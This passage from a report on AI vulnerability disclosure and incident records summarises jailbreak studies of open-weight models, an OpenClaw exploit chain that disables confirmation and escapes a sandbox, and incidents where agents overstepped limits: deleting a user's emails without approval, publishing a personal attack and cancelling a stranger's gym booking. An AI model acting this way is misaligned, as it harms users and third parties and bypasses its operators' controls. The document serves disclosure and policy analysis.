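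Stanford CRFM's transparency scores can mislead someone who wants to report a flaw, because they don't measure whether a developer is willing to receive reports. Its *Mistral Transparency Report* gives Mistral full marks on the disclosure policy indicator because the company's ban on testing makes clear that it has no such policy. DeepSeek scored zero even though it has an address for reports.

DeepSeek's terms prohibit testing its systems for vulnerabilities without permission. But DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows any modification, and Alibaba released Qwen 3 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Someone who tests a downloaded copy on their own computer is therefore probably safe from a complaint under those terms, but someone who repeats the test on the company's website may not be.

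A disclosure policy written for hosted products can fit open weights poorly. Under Google's older criteria (Google, 2023), extracting a model's exact weights qualified for a reward only if the model was confidential. Google also excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools. OpenAI invites reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" in its systems, but a copy of gpt-oss on someone else's computer is not one of OpenAI's systems in the usual sense.

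Stanford did not assess Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. A finder with a flaw in Kimi can look for a contact on the model's page or Moonshot's website, and try CERT/CC if nobody replies. Finders may also have to set their own deadline. Piao and colleagues report that 65% of policies that mention AI commit to a response time, compared with 31% of other policies.

Finders can also sell a report to 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in generative AI that Mozilla founded in 2024. They first send a short summary, and 0DIN promises to say within three business days whether the flaw is in scope. The company whose model is affected gets the report, but the public may wait a long time. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* shows 92 reports and keeps 832 hidden, and 0DIN offers paying customers "hundreds of days" of early access. In one case, 0DIN (2026) waited 190 days after the disclosure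 date to publish a jailbreak of Mistral Large. The programme pays researchers for work that many developers won't reward, but people who run the weights without a subscription are among the last to learn about the flaws.

### What tests of many models found

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues tested eight open-weight models for Cisco. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, chosen at random from a private collection. They then ran longer conversations, usually of five to ten turns, in which an attacking model adapted to each reply. These conversations used 96 harmful goals and five strategies. An attack succeeded if the model produced harmful content, revealed information it should have kept private or bypassed its restrictions.

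| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Conversations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The average success rate rose from 13% for single prompts to 64% for conversations. Every model failed often enough that a report about just one of them would miss the wider problem. But the rates varied widely, from 26% to 93%, so developers' choices seem to matter. Chang and colleagues credit Gemma's result to Google's emphasis on safety. Size may also explain it, since Gemma was by far the smallest model and may have been less capable of giving a harmful answer.

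The exact rates may be unreliable. Cisco sells protection against these attacks and used its own product for the test. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, wrote the attacks and judged whether they worked, and Chang and colleagues warn that it may have counted some failed attacks as successes and some successful ones as failures. The number of conversations is also unclear. Applying five strategies to 96 goals would take 480 conversations per model, but the paper gives a total of 499 for all eight models. Cisco tested no closed models, so its results cannot show that open-weight models are easier to jailbreak. CERT/CC's case suggests that closed models share at least some of these weaknesses.

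Later tests also found that the problem is widespread. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, found that prefill attacks, a class of jailbreak, worked on all the major open-weight models, though some reasoning models resisted the generic versions. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that the *TamperBench* team could defeat the safeguards of all 21 models it tested. This result isn't directly comparable to Cisco's, because the team modified the models instead of only prompting them and the 21 included several versions of the same models.

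F5 Labs found more variation in its July 2026 index of resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections, where a higher score is better. Qwen3.5-397B scored 81, GLM-5.2 scored 47, and the leader, the closed model Claude Sonnet 5, scored 93. Rankings also depended on the test. Qwen3.5-122B scored 31 on that index but 90 on a test of longer attacks against agents. F5 sells AI security products, but its scores are a good reason for a notice to name the exact model version and the kind of attack.

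### Whether to publish a flaw nobody can patch

An embargo normally ends when a fix is released, but a flaw in published weights may never be fixed. A jailbreak prompt that works on today's copies will still work on them in five years, which is the best argument for keeping the prompt secret.

Keeping a jailbreak secret offers limited protection, because someone running their own copy of the model hardly needs one. They can retrain the model or download a version that no longer refuses. The jailbreak matters more to a company that offers the model to the public, for example as a customer-service chatbot, because outsiders can send it prompts but cannot change its weights. The company can screen inputs and outputs, limit what the chatbot can do or choose another model, but it first has to know about the problem.

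The finder should therefore usually publish the flaw's existence and the affected versions, but keep the working prompts private. They can share the prompts with the developer and with companies that run the model for others. A few weeks' notice is probably enough for the companies to add filters. If the same jailbreak works on hosted models, as in CERT/CC's case, and the companies hosting them are making progress on fixes, the finder should wait longer, because those fixes will reach all their users.

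Finders should disclose more about a planted trigger than about leaked data. Companies cannot block a trigger phrase they don't know, and whoever planted it already knows it. Publishing the phrase lets other attackers use it, so the finder should warn hosting sites and large users first, then publish it so that people can test their own copies and derivatives of the model. If a model repeats private records, the finder can announce that, but should keep any prompt that retrieves them secret unless the data has become harmless, such as a password that its owner has since changed.

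### What a useful notice would contain

Suppose a finder discovers that Tern-8B, an invented open-weight model, helps write malware after a certain kind of conversation. A useful notice would include:

- the affected versions, 1.0 and 1.1, with the fingerprints of their weight files, and the result for version 1.2, which resisted the attack
- the derivatives tested, such as two popular compressed copies that have the fault and a retrained medical version that does not
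- the conditions, for example 41 successes in 50 attempts at the recommended settings, with no filter
- who is at risk, mainly companies that let the public talk to the model
- what those companies can do, such as moving to version 1.2 or screening the model's answers, and whether the finder tested either measure
- the dates of the report and of the developer's reply, including any disagreement
- a contact from whom companies running the model can request the working prompts

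CERT/CC's note included the dates and one reply, but no model versions, success rates or advice for people running their own copies. The missing details would have let a company using DeepSeek's weights check whether it was affected.

The finder can publish the notice through CERT/CC or on their own site, and submit it to AVID, a public database of AI flaws. The developer should put the notice at the top of the model's page and keep the page online after withdrawing the files. Anyone who publishes a derivative should copy the notice to their own page and add their own test results.

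## Recording harm: AI incident databases compared with CVE

A CVE record looks much the same whether attackers have used a flaw against thousands of people or nobody has ever used it. CISA's catalogue shows that someone has exploited a flaw, but not who suffered or what they lost. Several other registers are meant to record the harm AI does, including harm that involves no vulnerability. Their criteria for what to count differ, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025 on what an AI "incident" is.

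### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harm and near harm from AI. People submit news articles, court filings and other public sources, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), revised on 1 October, contains the rules that the database's editors follow. An editor has to identify a specific event, an AI system that played a part in it, and someone or something that suffered more than ordinary inconvenience. It must also be unlikely that the harm would have happened in much the same way without the AI. At least one source must support all this, but the editors do not investigate the claims themselves, so the incident titles often include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

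Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot's dangerous movement qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually doesn't if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because its own safeguard worked.

The AI Incident Database classes a vulnerability that has harmed nobody separately, as an "issue". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes how such reports piled up in the review queue during the database's first two years. A vulnerability becomes an incident when attackers use it or when a real target narrowly escapes harm. A researcher's proof of concept is not enough. By contrast, a CVE entry requires a weakness, but nobody needs to have been harmed by it.

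The database's incident numbers had reached at least 1646 by late November 2026. According to RockCyber, a security consultancy, the 2026 AI Index lists 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. This 55% rise could reflect wider use of AI or more press coverage as well as more danger. Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting are probably over-represented, and they advise against treating the counts as safety rates.

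### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger register, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which relies on software instead of editors. It listed about 19,533 entries on 2 December 2026, up from about 18,935 three weeks earlier, an increase of roughly 30 a day.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor creates entries from news articles. A news service collects more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. A third model writes each entry's title, summary and labels from three of the articles, and helps merge similar entries. The OECD does not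 independently verify the articles, and is still building a way for people to submit cases directly.

The hazards include forecasts and warnings. On 1 December the monitor added a prediction that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. Another entry from that day combines a break-in by OpenAI's models into a simulated network in the UK with a real attack on Canadian government systems, which also has its own entry. The monitor labels the combined entry an incident, although nobody was using the simulated network. The total therefore measures newspaper coverage of AI better than it measures how many people AI has harmed, which fits the OECD's description of the site as a "media discourse monitor".

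### AVID, AIAAIC, ATLAS and the MIT tracker

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs AVID, the AI database closest to CVE in what it covers. AVID accepts vulnerabilities and hazards in any AI system, so a finder can submit a model flaw that a CNA would reject. According to the survey by Longpre and colleagues, AVID publishes reports but does not coordinate them with other organisations.

AIAAIC is a hand-edited collection that covers algorithms, automation and AI, and includes controversies as well as incidents. An entry may therefore describe a public dispute over a system without showing that the system harmed anyone.

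ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. It has public case studies, including researchers' demonstrations, and a separate site where organisations can report incidents. According to Longpre and colleagues, reports made through that site are shared with other organisations but not with the public. A company may be willing to report an embarrassing attack under this arrangement, but outsiders cannot check or count the reports.

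The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its records from the AI Incident Database and labels them by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. The labels make the records easier to analyse, but the tracker omits any event that the database's editors missed.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The security company Enkrypt AI presents its *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) as a "CVE for agent incidents". It gives each event a permanent number and records what the agent did, what triggered it and whether anyone was harmed. Anyone can propose an event through a form.

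*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, CVE records, GitHub advisories, company disclosures and court documents, and found 602 candidates, then merged 115 duplicates. Every record needs a source that the team has opened and a sentence copied from it. The team set aside another 52 leads because it could not retrieve a source that supported them.

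One person made or settled all the original labels, and a second person then checked all 487 records. The second person could see the existing labels, so the check could catch mistakes but not measure how often two people would independently agree.

The registry records separately how an event became public and whether it caused real harm:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm | Share |
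|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure, with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All | 487 | 184 | 38% |

More than half of the registry's entries are disclosures or demonstrations, but only five of these are among its 184 harmful events. In one of the five, a researcher's code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part.

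Almost half of the harmful events had no attacker. Some of these involved physical machines, but of the 81 generative agents that caused harm by their own actions, 34 also did so without an attacker. CVE is not designed to record most of these events, and some security tests leave them out too. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every case began with an attacker's instruction.

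### Why 24% is not a failure rate

Those 81 harmful events are 24% of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. The records include only events that somebody published and the team found, and many are demonstrations that were never likely to have a victim. The 24% is not the rate at which agents cause harm, because calculating that rate would require knowing how many agents people were running or how many tasks the agents attempted.

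The share therefore depends heavily on who publishes. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Without that site, the share would be 81 of 261, or 31%. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources, the share rose to 40%. If the site had instead published 100 more harmless demonstrations, agents would have been no safer, but the share would have fallen to 81 of 436, or about 19%.

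Comparisons between types of agent have the same problem. Real harm appears in 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents and 8% of the records for agents that ask for approval before acting. This difference is not strong evidence that approval steps reduce harm, because the second group has only 25 records, and 23 of them are disclosures or demonstrations. The other two are a real attack and a safety failure, and both caused harm.

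Kumar and colleagues give most of these warnings themselves and do not claim to estimate how often agents fail. They also acknowledge that their employer sells security products for agents. They plan a corrections process independent of their employer, but it was not running when they completed the dataset.

### How the registers differ from CVE

| | CVE | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Agent Incident Registry |
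|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | A vulnerability that can be fixed independently | An event or connected series of events | A group of news articles about one event | An event, campaign, coordinated advisory or distinct vulnerability |
| Evidence required | A public reference; no independent reproduction | At least one source for the event, the AI's role and the harm | News coverage | A retrieved source and an exact quotation |
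| Who decides | A CNA, often the supplier | Human editors | Language models | A human curator |
| Identifier | CVE, year and number | Incident number | Title and date; no standard number shown | AIR, year and number |
| Developer told | Usually, before publication | Not a condition of entry | No step for this | Not a condition of entry |
| Fix tracked | Fixed versions, when supplied | Responses, such as a suspension or correction | Not systematically | Any remedy the source describes |
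| Machine-readable | Yes, including affected products and versions | Yes, as a downloadable database | Partly, through labels for harm, industry and country | Yes, in JSON and CSV |

A machine-readable format is less useful for incident records than for CVE records. Researchers can download and sort incident records, but administrators cannot use them with a scanner to check whether a particular machine is at risk.

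The labels are also incomplete. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported that 214 incidents had labels from one detailed scheme for classifying harm. In the Agent Incident Registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records do not establish whether a safeguard worked. Users can find similar cases in the registry but cannot calculate which safeguards work best.

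### A vulnerability with no known victim

OpenClaw's one-click flaw, CVE-2026-25253, is a serious vulnerability that nobody is known to have exploited. Its CVE record lists the version users should install. MITRE also has an ATLAS case study of the flaw, AML.CS0050, which cites the CVE ID and describes the researcher's whole attack. After the owner clicks a link, the attacker changes OpenClaw's settings to turn off confirmation, escapes the sandbox and runs commands on the computer. Unlike the CVE record alone, the case study helps a security team look for signs of each step.

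The flaw does not appear among the five incidents on AI Incident Database's *OpenClaw* page in late November 2026. This follows from the rule on proofs of concept, although the database could hold the flaw as an issue. The five incidents are:

- malicious skills that stole passwords and keys
- an agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer
- the reported deletion of a Meta employee's emails
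- an agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list
- a suspected China-linked attack on Taiwanese government systems, in which the hackers used OpenClaw as one of their tools

None of the summaries mentions a numbered vulnerability in OpenClaw itself, even though the project had published more than 500 advisories by the end of April. This is some evidence that most of those flaws have not caused widely reported harm, but it is weak because a theft from a home computer may never reach a newspaper, and the victim may not know which flaw the thief used.

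The OECD monitor's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) covers several vulnerabilities in one entry, along with the news that Meta and other companies had banned the software. The summary gives no CVE IDs or fixed versions, so a user could learn that OpenClaw was risky but not which version to install.

The monitor does cover a danger that OpenClaw's security policy excludes. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026) describes more than 1,800 installations that were open to the internet and leaked keys and other credentials. The owners may have caused the leaks by ignoring OpenClaw's advice, in which case there would be no flaw to assign a CVE number.

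### A harm with no vulnerability

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to delete or archive, and to wait for her approval. On 23 February she posted that she had instead watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* reproduces the post.

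Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, when an agent shortens a long conversation to fit within the model's limit. No attacker was involved. Yue had asked for confirmation in a message to the model, and OpenClaw's software was not enforcing that request. A CNA therefore has little reason to assign the case a CVE ID.

Reports differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Çıtak (2026) gives more than 200 and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives "hundreds", while Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* describes the loss of the entire inbox. The title of AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent "Reportedly Tried to Delete" the emails.

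All of these accounts go back to Yue, who was the only witness. Her job makes her credible, and she gained little from an embarrassing story about her own mistake, so it is reasonable to accept that the agent deleted emails without her approval. The number of emails deleted is uncertain. The AI Incident Database's wording is more cautious than her post. The case would qualify for that database even if Yue had stopped the agent before it deleted anything, because her run to the computer was an intervention from outside the system.

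The two registers also differ in speed. The OECD entry has the same date as Yue's post, while the AI Incident Database created its record on 18 June, almost four months later, and attached one article. But the OECD's faster approach can produce duplicates. A second entry, OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), is dated five days after the first and combines the deletion with unrelated security problems. The OECD collects articles about an event for four days and warns that later ones may become a separate entry, so someone counting entries could count the deletion of Yue's emails twice.

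### Where the two cases appear

In this table, "eligible" means that a register's scope covers the case, whether or not anyone has added it.

| Register | One-click flaw | Deleted emails |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2026-25253 | Not eligible on the known facts |
| AI Incident Database | Eligible as an issue | Incident 1542 |
| OECD monitor | Eligible as a hazard | Two entries |
| AIAAIC | Eligible | Eligible |
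| AVID | Eligible | The hazard is eligible, but not the event |
| MITRE ATLAS | Case study AML.CS0050 | Eligible for private incident sharing |
| MIT tracker | Not eligible without an AI Incident Database record | Eligible through Incident 1542 |
| Agent Incident Registry | Eligible as a disclosed vulnerability | Eligible as a safety failure |

Only some of these registers refer to each other. The ATLAS case study gives the CVE ID, and the Agent Incident Registry allows but does not require links to both CVE and ATLAS. The MIT tracker depends on the AI Incident Database, whose page for Yue's case has a notice about the OECD monitor. The OECD's page has a section for matching records in other databases. But someone starting with a CVE record has no standard way to find out whether the flaw has harmed anyone.

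In the gym case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was booking classes for its user when it discovered that the gym's software let it cancel other members' reservations. It tested this by removing somebody from a waiting list, and then could not restore their place. The software's maker needs a vulnerability report to fix the permission check, while the harm to the person who lost their place belongs in an incident record. The AI Incident Database's main fields cover the developer, the user of the AI, the people harmed and the systems involved, but not a CVE ID that would connect the harm to the flaw.

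### Whether AI needs its own CVE

The best argument for copying CVE is that it gives each vulnerability one name that everyone can use. Kumar and colleagues had to merge 115 duplicates before they could count anything, and the OECD monitor has at least two entries for Yue's emails. A permanent number for each incident would make duplicates easier to spot. It would also help people find later corrections, such as a better estimate of how many emails the agent deleted.

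CVE's rules for counting are harder to copy. CNAs can separate vulnerabilities by whether a developer can fix them independently, but events have no similar test. The Agent Incident Registry gives a whole campaign one record, however many victims it has. The AI Incident Database may record both the campaign and an attack within it. Both approaches are reasonable, but they produce different totals from the same facts.

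CVE also lets suppliers assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. But suppliers would be poor judges of whether those products had harmed somebody, since admitting harm could damage their reputation or expose them to a lawsuit. Editors, regulators or another independent body would have to decide, often without the agent's logs. They could rarely settle a dispute by reproducing the event, as a maintainer can with a coding error.

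The biggest difference is how people use the records. A CVE record can lead to an update, but Yue's case has no fixed version to list, and even a perfect record of it would not trigger an alert on anyone else's computer. After reading it, other users could still back up their email, or OpenClaw's developers could enforce confirmation in code.

AI needs shared incident numbers, but aviation is a closer model than CVE for recording harm. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System combines several reports of the same event into one record, and NASA warns that the reports cannot show how often such events happen. Vulnerabilities in agent frameworks already qualify for CVE identifiers, and a second numbering system for them would create more duplicates. New identifiers are easier to justify for model flaws that CNAs reject. AVID or GCVE could number these without implying that every flaw has harmed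 someone or has a patch.

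## What the law requires and whom it leaves out

The incident registers rely on voluntary reports. The EU and California now require some reports, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. These requirements apply mainly to companies that sell software or train the largest AI models. Most apply only after an attack or serious harm, so a finder who reports an unexploited flaw to an unpaid maintainer still relies on convention.

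### Reporting under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024).

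The duty to report a vulnerability begins when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Neither a researcher's demonstration nor a new CVE record is enough. An incident is severe if it damages, or could damage, a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it has let, or could let, malicious code into the product or a user's systems.

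The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

| Stage | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the full notification |

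If nobody can fix or mitigate an exploited flaw, the final report never falls due.

The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform that ENISA runs. The report goes to ENISA and to the national response team in the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions, and that team passes it to other national teams. A company with no base in the EU reports to the country of its authorised representative, then of its main importer, then of its main distributor. If it has none of these, it reports to the country where it has the most users, which the maker of a free download may have to guess.

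A manufacturer is "aware" once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. When the platform opened, it did not record that moment for exploited vulnerabilities, so companies need their own records. The platform's countdown can also mislead them because, as ENISA explains, it sets the second deadline 48 hours after the early warning. A company that sends the warning two hours after becoming aware therefore sees a deadline at hour 50, although the law allows 72 hours.

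Reporting a flaw to the authorities does not make it public. A response team can delay passing the report on while the parties coordinate disclosure, so a manufacturer can meet its reporting duty without breaking an embargo. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If it is slow to do so, the response team may tell them instead.

The duty covers products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. It does not cover attacks the manufacturer knew about before 11 September. A company that sells a product containing Flowise had nothing to file if it learned in April that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Flowise. If it first learned of the attacks in October, it had 24 hours to send a warning, even though the flaw was a year old.

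### When an open-source project becomes commercial

The CRA applies to open-source software only when someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the Commission's July guidance on when this is the case. Whoever publishes the software and controls its releases is responsible for it. People who only contribute code have no duties. Anyone who charges for the software itself becomes its manufacturer.

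If an individual offers both a free and a paid version, the CRA does not cover the free one. A company or foundation that does the same has lighter duties for its free version.

The guidance is more favorable to maintainers than the CRA's preamble. The preamble lists paid technical support and donations that exceed a project's costs among the possible signs of commercial activity. Under the guidance, offering paid support separately does not show an intention to profit, and neither does a donation link, even if donations exceed costs. Donations do count as commercial if they work as a price, for example when only donors get certain features. Having a few sponsors probably doesn't make a maintainer's project commercial, but the guidance is not binding and a court could disagree.

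Free software may also count as commercial under the CRA if users have to let the developer process their personal data for any purpose beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability. An agent that made users share their chats for advertising would be an example.

### Foundations and other stewards

The lighter duties apply to "open-source software stewards". A steward must be an organisation, not an individual, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. OpenClaw's foundation probably qualifies if other companies build OpenClaw into products they sell. Under the preamble, regular contributions from such companies count as evidence of commercial use, and Tencent already supplies full-time maintainers.

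Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators. They must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they are involved in development. They must report severe incidents only when these affect systems they provide for that development, such as a server that builds releases.

The stewards' duty to make these reports is in Article 24, which applies from 11 December 2027, as ENISA confirms. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* wrongly gives the start date as 11 September 2026, which is the date for manufacturers under Article 14. The guidance is still useful to volunteers because it explains that the Linux Foundation's hosting entities will act as stewards for their projects.

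A manufacturer that breaks the CRA's reporting rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission explains that the CRA was meant to spare stewards from fines, but the original exemption covered only paragraphs 3 to 9 of the article on penalties, and fines for reporting failures are in paragraph 2. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) corrected the exemption to "paragraphs 2 to 9". The correction also protects micro and small companies that miss the 24-hour deadline, though regulators can still fine them for missing the 72-hour one.

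### What a company owes the maintainer

Suppose a company sells an office assistant built on Mailhand, the fictional email agent. At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, the company confirms that attackers are using a new Mailhand flaw against its customers. It must send an early warning by 09:00 on Tuesday and a full notification by 09:00 on Thursday. If it releases an update on Friday 5 March, the final report is due by 19 March.

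The CRA does not require the company to tell Mailhand's maintainer until December 2027, when Article 13 starts to apply. A manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component must then report it to whoever maintains the component, whether or not anyone has exploited it, and share any fix it has written.

This could help volunteers more than any other part of the CRA, because companies that profit from their code will have to send them fixes. It could also add to their queues, because twenty companies using Mailhand could each send the same report, and the CRA does not require them to check with one another first.

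A company can avoid these duties if it runs the agent only on its own servers. The CRA covers software that users install or run themselves, along with any remote processing the software needs. It generally leaves out software that people use only through a website, although other EU security rules cover larger cloud providers.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires reports of harm, and does not require developers to report a vulnerability that has harmed nobody. It defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

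- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The loss of Summer Yue's emails would probably not qualify.

Two groups have to report. The first is developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, they must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Signatories to the Commission's voluntary code of practice also promise a first report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

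Among general-purpose models, the AI Act's duty to report incidents covers only those with systemic risk, whether or not their weights are published. The Act excuses developers of open models from some documentation, but not when the model has systemic risk.

The threshold leaves out some well-known models. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, the base of its R1 model, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion words or word fragments of training text. A common estimate of the computation used in training is six times the product of these two numbers, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the EU threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and newer open models may have used much more computing power. Someone who retrains published weights at home is very unlikely to reach the threshold.

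The second group is providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 73 gives them 15 days to report a serious incident to the national regulator. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupted infrastructure or involved a widespread breach of rights.

A July 2026 amendment, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, has delayed the practical effect of these deadlines. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for other high-risk systems from 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the rules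 that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, so the duty seems to have little to apply to until December 2027.

The AI Act does not usually cover free agent frameworks. Article 2 exempts AI systems released under open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. A company that turns a framework into a recruitment tool takes on the high-risk duties.

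### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws cover an even smaller group of developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU threshold. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

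Critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A flaw that let strangers run commands through thousands of personal agents would not normally meet any of these definitions.

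Every developer above the computing threshold must report, but fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act also has a $500 million revenue threshold, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law for large frontier developers, takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

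### The rules applied to four actors

| Actor | Cyber Resilience Act | EU AI Act | US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with a popular free agent project | No duty, unless they start charging or otherwise make the project commercial | Usually none | None |
| Foundation that hosts an agent project | Probably a steward; reports exploited flaws from 11 December 2027; no fines | Usually none | None |
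| Company selling an installable product built on the project | Reports exploited flaws and severe incidents now; must tell the maintainer about component flaws from 11 December 2027 | Reports serious incidents if the product is high-risk, from December 2027 or 2028 | None, unless it also trains a frontier model |
| Large foreign developer of open weights | Covers software it supplies commercially; unclear for weights alone | Reports serious incidents if the model has systemic risk | Depends on computing power and, for some duties and fines, revenue |

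Whether the CRA covers the foreign developer is the hardest case to determine. The CRA defines software as computer code, and a file of weights is mostly numbers, so weights may not count. Even if they do, it is unclear whether the developer is supplying them commercially. The developer could argue that it isn't, because it gives them away. A regulator could reply that the free model attracts customers to the developer's paid service, and the CRA can treat free software as commercial when its maker uses it to monetise something else.

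The AI Act applies more clearly, since it covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU. Regulators may still struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or assets there.

The exemption for hobbyists is reasonable, because a 24-hour reporting deadline would mostly lead volunteers to stop publishing. But it also means that nobody has to tell the authorities or the users when attackers exploit a free AI agent on home computers and no company sells a product containing it.

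### Legal protection for finders

Anyone may report a vulnerability to a national response team or ENISA under Article 15 of the CRA. The recipient must keep the information confidential, and a report does not by itself create new obligations or increase the finder's liability. These protections apply from December 2027. ENISA's platform does not accept voluntary reports yet, so finders should write to the national team directly.

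The CRA's protection covers the act of reporting, but the law expressly allows criminal prosecution. A finder who broke into a stranger's gateway to confirm a flaw could still face charges for the break-in. Article 15 also concerns products with digital elements, so it may not protect someone who reports that a model gives dangerous medical advice.

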